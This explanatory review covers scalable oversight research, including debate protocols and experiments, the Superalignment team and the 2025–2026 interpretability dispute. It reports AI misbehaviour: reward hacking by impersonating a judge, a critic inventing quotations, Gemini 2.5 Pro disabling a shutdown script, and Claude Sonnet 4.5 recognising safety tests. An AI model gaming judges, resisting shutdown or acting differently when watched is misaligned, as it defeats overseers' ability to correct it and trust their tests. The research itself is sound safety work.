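A single adviser can convince a judge with limited time of an answer only if it has a short proof that the judge can check. Problems whose answers have such proofs roughly make up the class that computer scientists call NP. Two perfect debaters can convince the same judge of the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably far more.

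The proof by Irving and colleagues assumed perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. They knew that real judges might fall short, and they left this as an open empirical question, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. In Irving and colleagues' own experiment, the judge was a small neural network that tried to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89 percent of the time when two debaters took turns choosing them, one honest and one arguing for a wrong digit.

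### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, described a way for a dishonest debater to win, which she had seen in debates between people on physics questions. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob may be certain that the conclusion is false, but he has to point to the faulty step, and a guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. The judge can't let him win for saying that there must be an error somewhere, because he could say that about any long argument, including a sound one.

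The 2018 proof avoided this problem by assuming perfect debaters. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proof requires Bob to identify the flawed part of Alice's argument directly, which can take much more computation than Alice needed to produce it. Real AI systems have limited computing power, so the proof does not cover them. A 2023 protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras works for debaters with limited computing power, but only for a narrower class of problems.

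The same three researchers proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025. Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob now estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then challenges his estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the parts. In the example, Bob could give each step a probability of 99.9 percent. If errors are independent, the whole argument then has only about a 37 percent chance of being error-free, so Bob can reject it without locating the mistake. To beat him, Alice would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, but she doesn't know where the mistake is either.

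But Alice would also struggle if her 1,000-step argument were sound, because each of Bob's estimates would be wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point. The protocol therefore requires *stability*, meaning that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), this assumption lets an honest debater win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a few dishonest answers could still get through. Bob's winning strategy may also depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

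### The October 2026 protocol

Li and colleagues removed those last two weaknesses. In their example, Alice defends a claim that holds if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. She says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and Bob's chance falls to one in 50. Under the new rules, he can object that her argument is too sensitive to single errors, and she loses.

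The same method works for any agreed rule that combines the parts of an argument into a conclusion. Bob weights the parts so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He keeps the sum of all the weights, ρ, as small as possible. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is about 4. If ρ exceeds a limit set in advance, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random in proportion to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one with probability at least 1/ρ.

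Alice then has to defend that part in the same way, until the parts are simple enough for a person to judge. With d levels, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and a ρ of 4, that is at least one in 64, and about 300 repetitions would raise it to 99 percent. Checking everything would require a person to answer 99³, or about 970,000, questions.

Honesty is now the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for each individual question. The guarantee still assumes that an honest Alice can find an argument with a low ρ and answer its parts correctly, and that the person's final judgement is right. An ordinary mathematical proof, in which every step must hold, does badly under this protocol because ρ equals the number of steps.

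Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions, because it would still need a number of questions that grows like ρᵈ. The result is in the style of Gödel's theorem because it shows which assumption researchers would have to drop to go further. They think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but hope that a weaker change to the assumption might help.

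### The first experiments, 2022 to 2025

None of these theorems shows whether people can judge even the small final questions. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people questions about long stories they had no time to read in full, and showed them one or two rounds of arguments for opposing answers. The arguments did not make people's answers more accurate.

Longer debates produced better results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human debaters who could read the story and quote from it to judges who could not read it. The judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent under *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were then right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when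 they saw no arguments, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

In both studies the debaters could read something that the judge couldn't, so part of the gain may have come from the debaters finding the right passage. A person supervising a superhuman system might have all the evidence and still not understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) therefore included tasks, such as mathematics and coding, in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. With language models as judges, debate generally did better than consultancy, but on those tasks it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

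Judges with strong opinions are another difficulty, which the story experiments did not test because their judges had none. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream beliefs, accuracy rose from 64 to 71 percent after a debate and fell from 63 to 56 percent after a consultancy. Sceptics became more accurate after both, and the difference between the two was not significant.

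*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared the overseer's chance of success in four oversight games. Debate gave the best chance against an opponent stronger than the overseer by a fixed margin, but in all four games the chance fell as the overseen system became more capable.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI began the most ambitious attempt to organise this research around a deadline. It formed a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, and Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and to check that system's work with scalable oversight and other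 methods.

In December 2023 the team published a study of *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which it trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, comparable to GPT-2, to imitate people supervising something smarter than themselves. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model. The team measured how much GPT-4 closed the gap between the weak model's score and the score GPT-4 would get if trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60 percent, and GPT-4 scores 75 percent with the weak model's labels and 90 percent with correct ones, GPT-4 has closed half the gap. On language tasks the best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5.

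Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the team was formed. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team three years before its deadline and moved the remaining members to other groups. This was not a stall by the definition used here, because the leaders complained about the company's priorities rather than their own methods, and Leike continued the same research at Anthropic. OpenAI published no finding that the goal was out of reach.

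### Human judges in 2026

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examined one of the field's most encouraging results. In 2022, Sam Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic had found that people talking with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the model or people alone. Their study used sandwiching, a method in which the questions are too hard for the participants but not for experts, so that experts can check the outcome.

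Recchia and colleagues found that, on factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and accuracy was highest when they sent none. This suggests that many participants gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy beats both the person and the model alone as long as each knows things the other doesn't, but it provides no oversight of a model that knows more than the person about everything. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, where few participants could have already known the answer.

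In one study, researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Their final answers were right 74 percent of the time, or 73 percent if GPT-4 had also suggested what to check. They would have done as well by trusting GPT-4. Their confidence in its answers rose after the research even when those answers were wrong, often because they had found no evidence against them.

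These simple protocols were not debates, but they raise a problem for the debate studies too. In most of those studies the consultant is wrong half the time, and it is much harder to improve on a real system that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol did better than judges who only heard an advanced model argue for its own answer. Recchia, with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, also studied free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

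In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the early history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Participants chose a statement, watched Claude Opus 4.5 argue one or both sides, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

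| What participants saw | Right before | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One AI consultant | 51% | 49% |
| A debate on the same statements | 41% | 58% |
| A debate, then a question on related statements | 51% | 58% |
| A debate, then discussion with other people | 52% | 62% |
| A debate, then discussion with two AI systems | 50% | 57% |

The gain from the plain debate was statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also found a statistically significant gain, from 46 to 65 percent accuracy, when they combined several judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones. Discussion after a debate added almost nothing.

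These results are encouraging but modest. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the plain debate group started well below that, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. The two groups ended nine points apart, which could be chance with only about 90 and 80 people. Domain experts had not checked the statements, none of which required long reasoning.

Debaters trained to win would learn which tricks work on people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems argue about who was guilty in detective stories with known culprits. They then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an emphasis on first impressions. In a study of 369 people, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side with the rewritten speeches, whichever suspect it accused. No single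 trick had a significant effect. Liu and colleagues had kept only the rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so an average trick would probably do less, although training a debater over millions of rounds would also select for tricks that work.

### AI judges and debate training

Developers can't have a person judge every training example, so in practice most judges would be AI systems. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges much less consistently than it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but cut that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72 to 48 percent. In panels of copies of one model, minority judges that were right abandoned their answer more often than minority judges that were wrong corrected theirs. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

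Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic, run on the same model, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. They tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. In three pairs, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, it made no difference.

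In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a rewritten report on the same project, added mathematics problems in June 2026 and simplified the condition to a minimum level of ability in the judge. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. A single critique takes less computation than a full debate, but the theory depends on exchanges that go deeper with each round.

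All of these studies used existing models, but the original proposal was to train models by debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence so far that this can help. Reward hacking means that a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. The Google DeepMind team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. In the debate version, one copy of the model, Alice, solved a problem and another, Bob, criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times, and each copy's reward was its share of the votes.

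When Alice was trained without Bob, about 90 percent of her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic by 30 percent of the way through training, and her accuracy fell as her reward rose. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without him, and stayed near its peak. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without Bob and training with the correct answers. The stability matters more than the small gain at the peak, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

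Bob's behaviour was less reassuring. Kenton and colleagues had told him to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward for attacking them, and late in training he rarely conceded. With an even weaker judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. When his criticism had no length limit, he won almost every round by writing a great deal, so the team had to cap it at 150 words or fewer. Kenton and colleagues think debate training without such restrictions will probably lead to judge hacking.

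### Honesty and accuracy

The 2018 proposal was meant to make honesty the winning strategy. A judge's accuracy is a reasonable proxy for this, because a judge who is usually right usually rewards the honest side. But accuracy doesn't guarantee that honesty wins, since Bob became less honest even while the judge remained accurate enough for Alice to improve. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposed instead measuring how much better a protocol rewards telling the truth than deceiving the judge. Most experiments since then have still reported accuracy.

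Some researchers have also removed the dishonest opponent from debate. In Jiang and colleagues' alternative, two AI advisers that disagree work together to find out why, and either may change its position. Judges were right 62 percent of the time with this method and 49 percent with standard debate. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and write that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat either method. This assumption narrows the goal, because debate's founders wanted a method that would work even if the systems had reasons to deceive.

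The theorists have also narrowed their goal, from every problem in PSPACE to problems with stable arguments. They published their reasons, and Li and colleagues' lower bound shows why going further is hard. Theoretical work continues. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* examines how honest debaters could still reveal information they shouldn't, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* appeared in November 2026.

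The field still pursues a guarantee of honesty alongside measured accuracy, and some researchers work on both. Brown-Cohen, for example, co-wrote both the October protocol and Kenton and colleagues' training study. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025, is an attempt to connect the two aims. It lists what a full argument for safety would need besides debate, including a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that training explores enough strategies. Even with all of these, the argument would cover only low-stakes uses, where no single mistake is disastrous.

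The theoretical and experimental work still deals with very different kinds of debate. The theorems concern debates with many levels and a judge who is always right about the final question, whereas the experiments use a few short speeches and judges who make mistakes. Testing the October protocol with human judges would bring the two closer. The result would depend on how often people misjudge the final, simplest claims, because an error there can reward a dishonest debater even if the rest of the protocol works perfectly.

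## Mechanistic interpretability, 2020 to 2026

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside an AI system. Their founding goal was to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, so that people could read what a network computes as a programmer reads source code. In December 2025, one of the field's leading teams, at Google DeepMind, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up this goal. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere still pursue it.

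### Features, circuits and superposition

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that researchers with a copy of a neural network can see every parameter, the numbers set during training, and every activation, the intermediate results for a particular input. They don't know what the numbers mean. They can also run controlled experiments that no neuroscientist could run on a brain. For example, they can ask a model which sport Babe Ruth played, but replace the activations in one part of the network with those from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part helps supply the fact.

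In 2020 Chris Olah and five colleagues proposed studying neural networks in terms of features and circuits. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image. A *circuit* is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In a network that classifies photographs, they could tell from the weights that a car detector responds to windows in the upper part of its input and wheels in the lower part. The following year Olah and others, by then at Anthropic, compared the work to turning a compiled program back into source code.

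The same network showed why this is hard. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads its information about cars across neurons that respond mainly to dogs. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets its own direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons, instead of its own neuron. Two neurons can represent three features if the three directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is fully on, the other two each read −½, which the network can treat as zero. When two are on together, each reads only ½. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once, but a person looking at a single neuron sees a mixture of features.

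### Sparse autoencoders

From 2023 many researchers tried to undo superposition with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to describe the activations of the first. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction the SAE has learned, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present in the current input. An SAE can have thousands or millions of directions, far more than there are numbers in x. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding x accurately and penalizes it for using many directions at once. If superposition is the right explanation, the directions it learns should be the model's own features.

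Many of the directions found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked like concepts. In 2024 Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and when researchers strengthened it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The field came to put more effort into SAEs than into any other method as it grew, by Wiblin's account, from a handful of people to hundreds.

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against, so researchers relied on indirect scores. They measured how few directions an SAE used and how well the model predicted text when the SAE's copy replaced its real activations. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that copied more accurately with the same number of active directions. It later acknowledged that it could not say what this improvement meant. A perfect copy seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how small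 the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction of them. The SAE had 16 million directions, and with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The SAE could have captured most of GPT-4's knowledge or lost most of what made GPT-4 better than earlier models. The DeepMind team also noted that larger SAEs kept finding new concepts in the error left by smaller ones, so the error was more than noise.

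### Tests on probes and unlearning

The team then tried using SAEs for a practical task, detecting prompts from users with harmful aims. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported this work earlier in 2025. The standard tool is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations, with weights chosen to separate labelled examples. Smith and colleagues expected a probe built from a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer chances to fit accidental patterns in the training data. They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, which included new tricks for disguising harmful requests. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

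The ordinary probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 99.9 percent of the time on the unfamiliar set. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

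Smith and colleagues could not tell why. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or the SAEs may have failed to learn the right ones. The SAEs had also helped the method they were compared with, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two kinds of training prompt responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team corrected this flaw and others like it before the comparison.

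Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting such flaws. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warned that reconstruction scores may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

Results were also disappointing for *unlearning*, or making a model lose particular knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove dangerous biology from two small models. Switching off biology features was ineffective, but pushing them to negative values removed some of the knowledge with few side effects. Suppressing several features at once to cover more topics had side effects at least as large as those of an existing method. Later, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works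 for Unlearning* (2025) defended a version that adjusts features only under certain conditions, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) proposed another selective method. Nanda doubts that unlearning methods in general remove knowledge. He told Wiblin that they mostly suppress it, and that someone with full control of the model can easily recover it.

These studies are less independent than they look, since members of the DeepMind team co-wrote all of them except the two defences of unlearning. But the team had invested heavily in SAEs and had good reason to hope for better results, which makes its negative findings more believable. Smith and colleagues did not think any single failure was decisive. They were more troubled by how hard it was to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods, which should have been easier if SAEs were a big step forward. The team made SAEs a lower priority but did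 not abandon them. Three weeks after the December announcement, it released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs and related tools for other researchers.

### Why the team gave up the founding goal

The announcement lists several other obstacles. Networks can spread a feature across several layers. They also show *self-repair*, meaning that when researchers disable one part, others compensate, so the experiment doesn't reveal what the disabled part did. Recent models write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so researchers have a much longer process to explain. Researchers can train models that are easier to interpret, but the team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough for the most capable ones. The team suspects that networks combine clear structure, which explains their main behaviours, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It thinks past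 successes came from the clear structure.

The team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, and gave extra weight to the next two to five because artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive by then. Newer models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, including signs of scheming. The team thought its strongest argument was that the new approach seemed to work better.

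Under the heading "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team answers, "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". It adds that its actual goal is for AGI to go well, which does not require near-complete reverse-engineering. According to a footnote, the team had always hoped to serve this goal but in practice had concentrated on general understanding. "AGI going well" is broad enough to cover almost any later change of programme, as "supporting medical research" would have been for the polio foundation. But the team was unusually exact about what it was dropping, and Nanda explained the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

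### North Stars and proxy tasks

Under the new method, researchers choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well, such as detecting deception in future models. They can't experiment on future models, so they choose a proxy task on current ones. The main requirement is that success on the task should make them more confident that they have moved toward the North Star. Reconstruction error fails this requirement because nobody could say what a lower error would make possible.

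The team recommends one proxy task in which some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it. The team concedes that even this task is far from perfect. The investigators had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of their success amounted to a sophisticated text search.

The team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team investigated this without needing to examine the model's internals. They read its written reasoning, in which the model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied. For open-ended exploration, the team suggests a limit of about two weeks, after which researchers should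 either find a proxy task that confirms their insight or consciously decide to continue.

A proxy task can mislead as well. The team's example is a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which would pass a test but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the new approach, describes this as the approach's main risk, because the more researchers optimise a proxy, the less accurately it may measure progress towards the real goal. The team had already seen this happen with reconstruction error, a proxy that researchers reduced for months without finding out whether SAEs had become more useful. Under the new method, researchers have to ask about usefulness earlier, but they still have to answer honestly about a task on which they may have built their careers.

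### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 example

The team's main example came from Anthropic, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release on 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model did nothing wrong in any of them. But more than 80 percent of the time, its responses mentioned that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

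Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to reduce this awareness. In one version, they recorded the model's activations for the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario." and again with "real" in place of "fictional". The difference between the two is a *steering vector*, a direction that roughly represents "this is fictional". While the model worked on a scenario, they subtracted a multiple of this vector from its activations at every word. They made four vectors from such pairs of prompts and took ten more from an SAE.

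All 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Most either raised the rate of misbehaviour from 0 to between 1 and 5 percent or left it unchanged, while the most effective raised it to 8 or 9 percent. Ten random SAE directions reduced these mentions by less and produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model was not enough to cause the effect. The vectors might also have weakened the model's sense of ethics directly, which Anthropic thought less likely but could not rule out.

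The DeepMind team described the case as a broken safety test that interpretability researchers had fixed, and concluded that the original tests had measured the model's awareness of being tested instead of its alignment. Anthropic's results support a more moderate conclusion. The figure of about 8 percent comes from the most effective vectors on one set of artificial scenarios. In a test of research sabotage, the same treatment produced misbehaviour in at most a few of 50 trials, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in more than 40 percent. In a test involving financial crimes, the treatment produced none. Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing explained some, but not all, of the model's improvement over its predecessors.

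The example was also meant to show that a vector from one pair of prompts could do better than SAEs, despite the effort put into them. But SAEs were more useful here than the announcement suggests, mainly for discovering what to look for. Anthropic's researchers had used one to find that the model's features for fake and fictional content grew stronger during training. In a second experiment, one of those features was among the two vectors that increased the widest range of bad behaviour.

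The DeepMind team said this work was not mechanistic interpretability, because the vector controlled the model without explaining it. The team proposed widening its scope from "mechanistic AND interpretability" to "mechanistic OR interpretability", meaning any work that uses a model's internals or tries to explain its behaviour. Like the definition of nanotechnology by size, the new definition covers many projects that never shared the founding goal. The team said it did not particularly care whether it kept its old name.

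### Gao's defence of full understanding

Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, giving his personal opinion. He compared studying a model from outside to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, which can be confusing, whereas a proper debugger shows a programmer many wrong assumptions at once. Gao thought full understanding would help most when a model's outward behaviour fits several explanations, for example when researchers want to know whether it is scheming. He also expected full understanding to stay useful for longer, because someone who knows why a safety method works can better predict whether it will work on a very different future system.

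Gao argued that ambitious research does get feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with those their explanation predicts, then check whether the model still performs well. He acknowledged that all existing techniques score zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to start with looser measures and tighten them over time. Gao took the zero scores to mean that there is plenty of room for measurable progress, but they are also what one would expect if the DeepMind team were right that the goal is far out of reach.

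He acknowledged that fully understanding networks might be impossible. One commenter was sure it was, because no person could hold that much detail in mind, and thought any weaker version of the goal would hardly differ from the pragmatic approach. Another defended ambitious work by arguing that pragmatic methods are limited. If developers use a warning signal from inside a model to correct it, they give the model an incentive to hide the signal.

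Gao's best evidence was a study from the month before, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept across many neurons. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its performance on the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

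In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, a component that copies information from earlier words, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The model can still do the task without the rest of the network, but does badly if only the circuit is missing.

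Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten symbols but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would get the nesting depth wrong in long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The DeepMind team accepts successful predictions of this kind as proxy tasks, so by that standard this was progress in understanding.

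Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. They wrote that sparse models are extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Sparse models are also still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and attempts to use them to explain existing ordinary models are preliminary. Gao's modest next target was a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018.

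### Whether measured tasks crowd out understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog essay from the first half of 2026, argues that the DeepMind team's approach will gradually displace the study of how models work. It separates two measures of success, one for understanding a model and one for changing its behaviour. Looking inside a model takes extra work, but under the new approach researchers who do so compete with people who only change the prompt. The essay predicts that projects will survive if they improve the chosen measure, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. Its example is NLA, a method that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. The developers of NLA warned that the descriptions could include things that are not in the activations.

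This is a version of goal displacement, and the incentives are plausible, but the author names no project that researchers dropped for this reason. The DeepMind team could also answer that a proxy task can test understanding, as the hidden-goal exercise does. The SAE case counts against the argument, because researchers pursued understanding with a poor measure and learned little about whether they were succeeding.

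The disagreement is partly about how many people should do each kind of work. The DeepMind team wrote that ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as "one bet among several", but that it could not tell whether too many people were working on it. Team members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven science the field needed. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 people were working full-time on pragmatic interpretability, out of a field of hundreds. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published later that December, argued that both camps had missed something. In the comments on the announcement, Richard Ngo made a wider complaint about alignment research.

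### Results in 2026

On the ambitious side, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how much of a sparse model people could explain one weight at a time. They switched off a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. Then they tested the rule on new text. To pass, the rule had to account for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect and apply to no more than half of the text.

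| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| A second sparse model | 9.6% |
| An ordinary model with the same design as the second | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the best model still have no reliable rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) continues the search for better ways to find circuits. Much work remains even on very small models. AlgZoo, a collection posted in January 2026, consists of models that nobody had interpreted, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

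Developers kept examining models' internals before release for practical purposes. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that its internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this had affected its behaviour only modestly. Developers can use this when deciding how far to trust a safety test, even though they can't yet explain how the model recognises one.

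## The dispute over whether alignment research lowered its aims, 2024 to 2026

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up full reverse-engineering in December 2025, Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, complained in the comments that large parts of alignment research no longer even tried to solve alignment. A year earlier, John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, had published a postmortem of the whole field. Both think most alignment researchers have drifted toward easier work and persuaded themselves that it is what matters. Nearly everyone in the dispute has a stake in it. Wentworth and Ngo do the kind of theory they want more of, and their two most thorough critics work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

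### Wentworth on easy problems

Wentworth compares the field to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks selection alone could lead a field to work this way. In his example, two newcomers each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she doesn't know how to make progress on it, and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate and finishes some small experiments. He feels he is making progress and funders can see results, so he stays. After a few years, most of the field consists of people like Bob, whether or not their work matters.

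Wentworth adds that researchers who glimpse a hard problem often flinch, go back to something they can do, and justify it afterwards. The head of an AI company who needs a safety strategy will also tend to choose the adviser whose theory allows the company to keep building.

Wentworth acknowledges that the selection argument would work equally well if the easy problems were the right ones. The argument explains how a field could drift but can't show that alignment research did. He relied on earlier essays to support that claim, and told readers who disagreed with those essays that they were not his audience.

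One of Wentworth's claims could be checked. He blamed recruitment through student clubs of the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to use their money and careers to do the most good. He thought most club members lacked the technical background to make progress on the hard problems, and he wanted people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, in a community mostly separate from the existing field. Someone at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, replied that only about 20 percent of its participants over the last four rounds had been undergraduates. Student groups also ranked well below personal recommendations and posts on X as a source of applicants. Recruitment did help displace nanotechnology's founding goal, but the scientists who joined that field brought their own projects, unlike most students.

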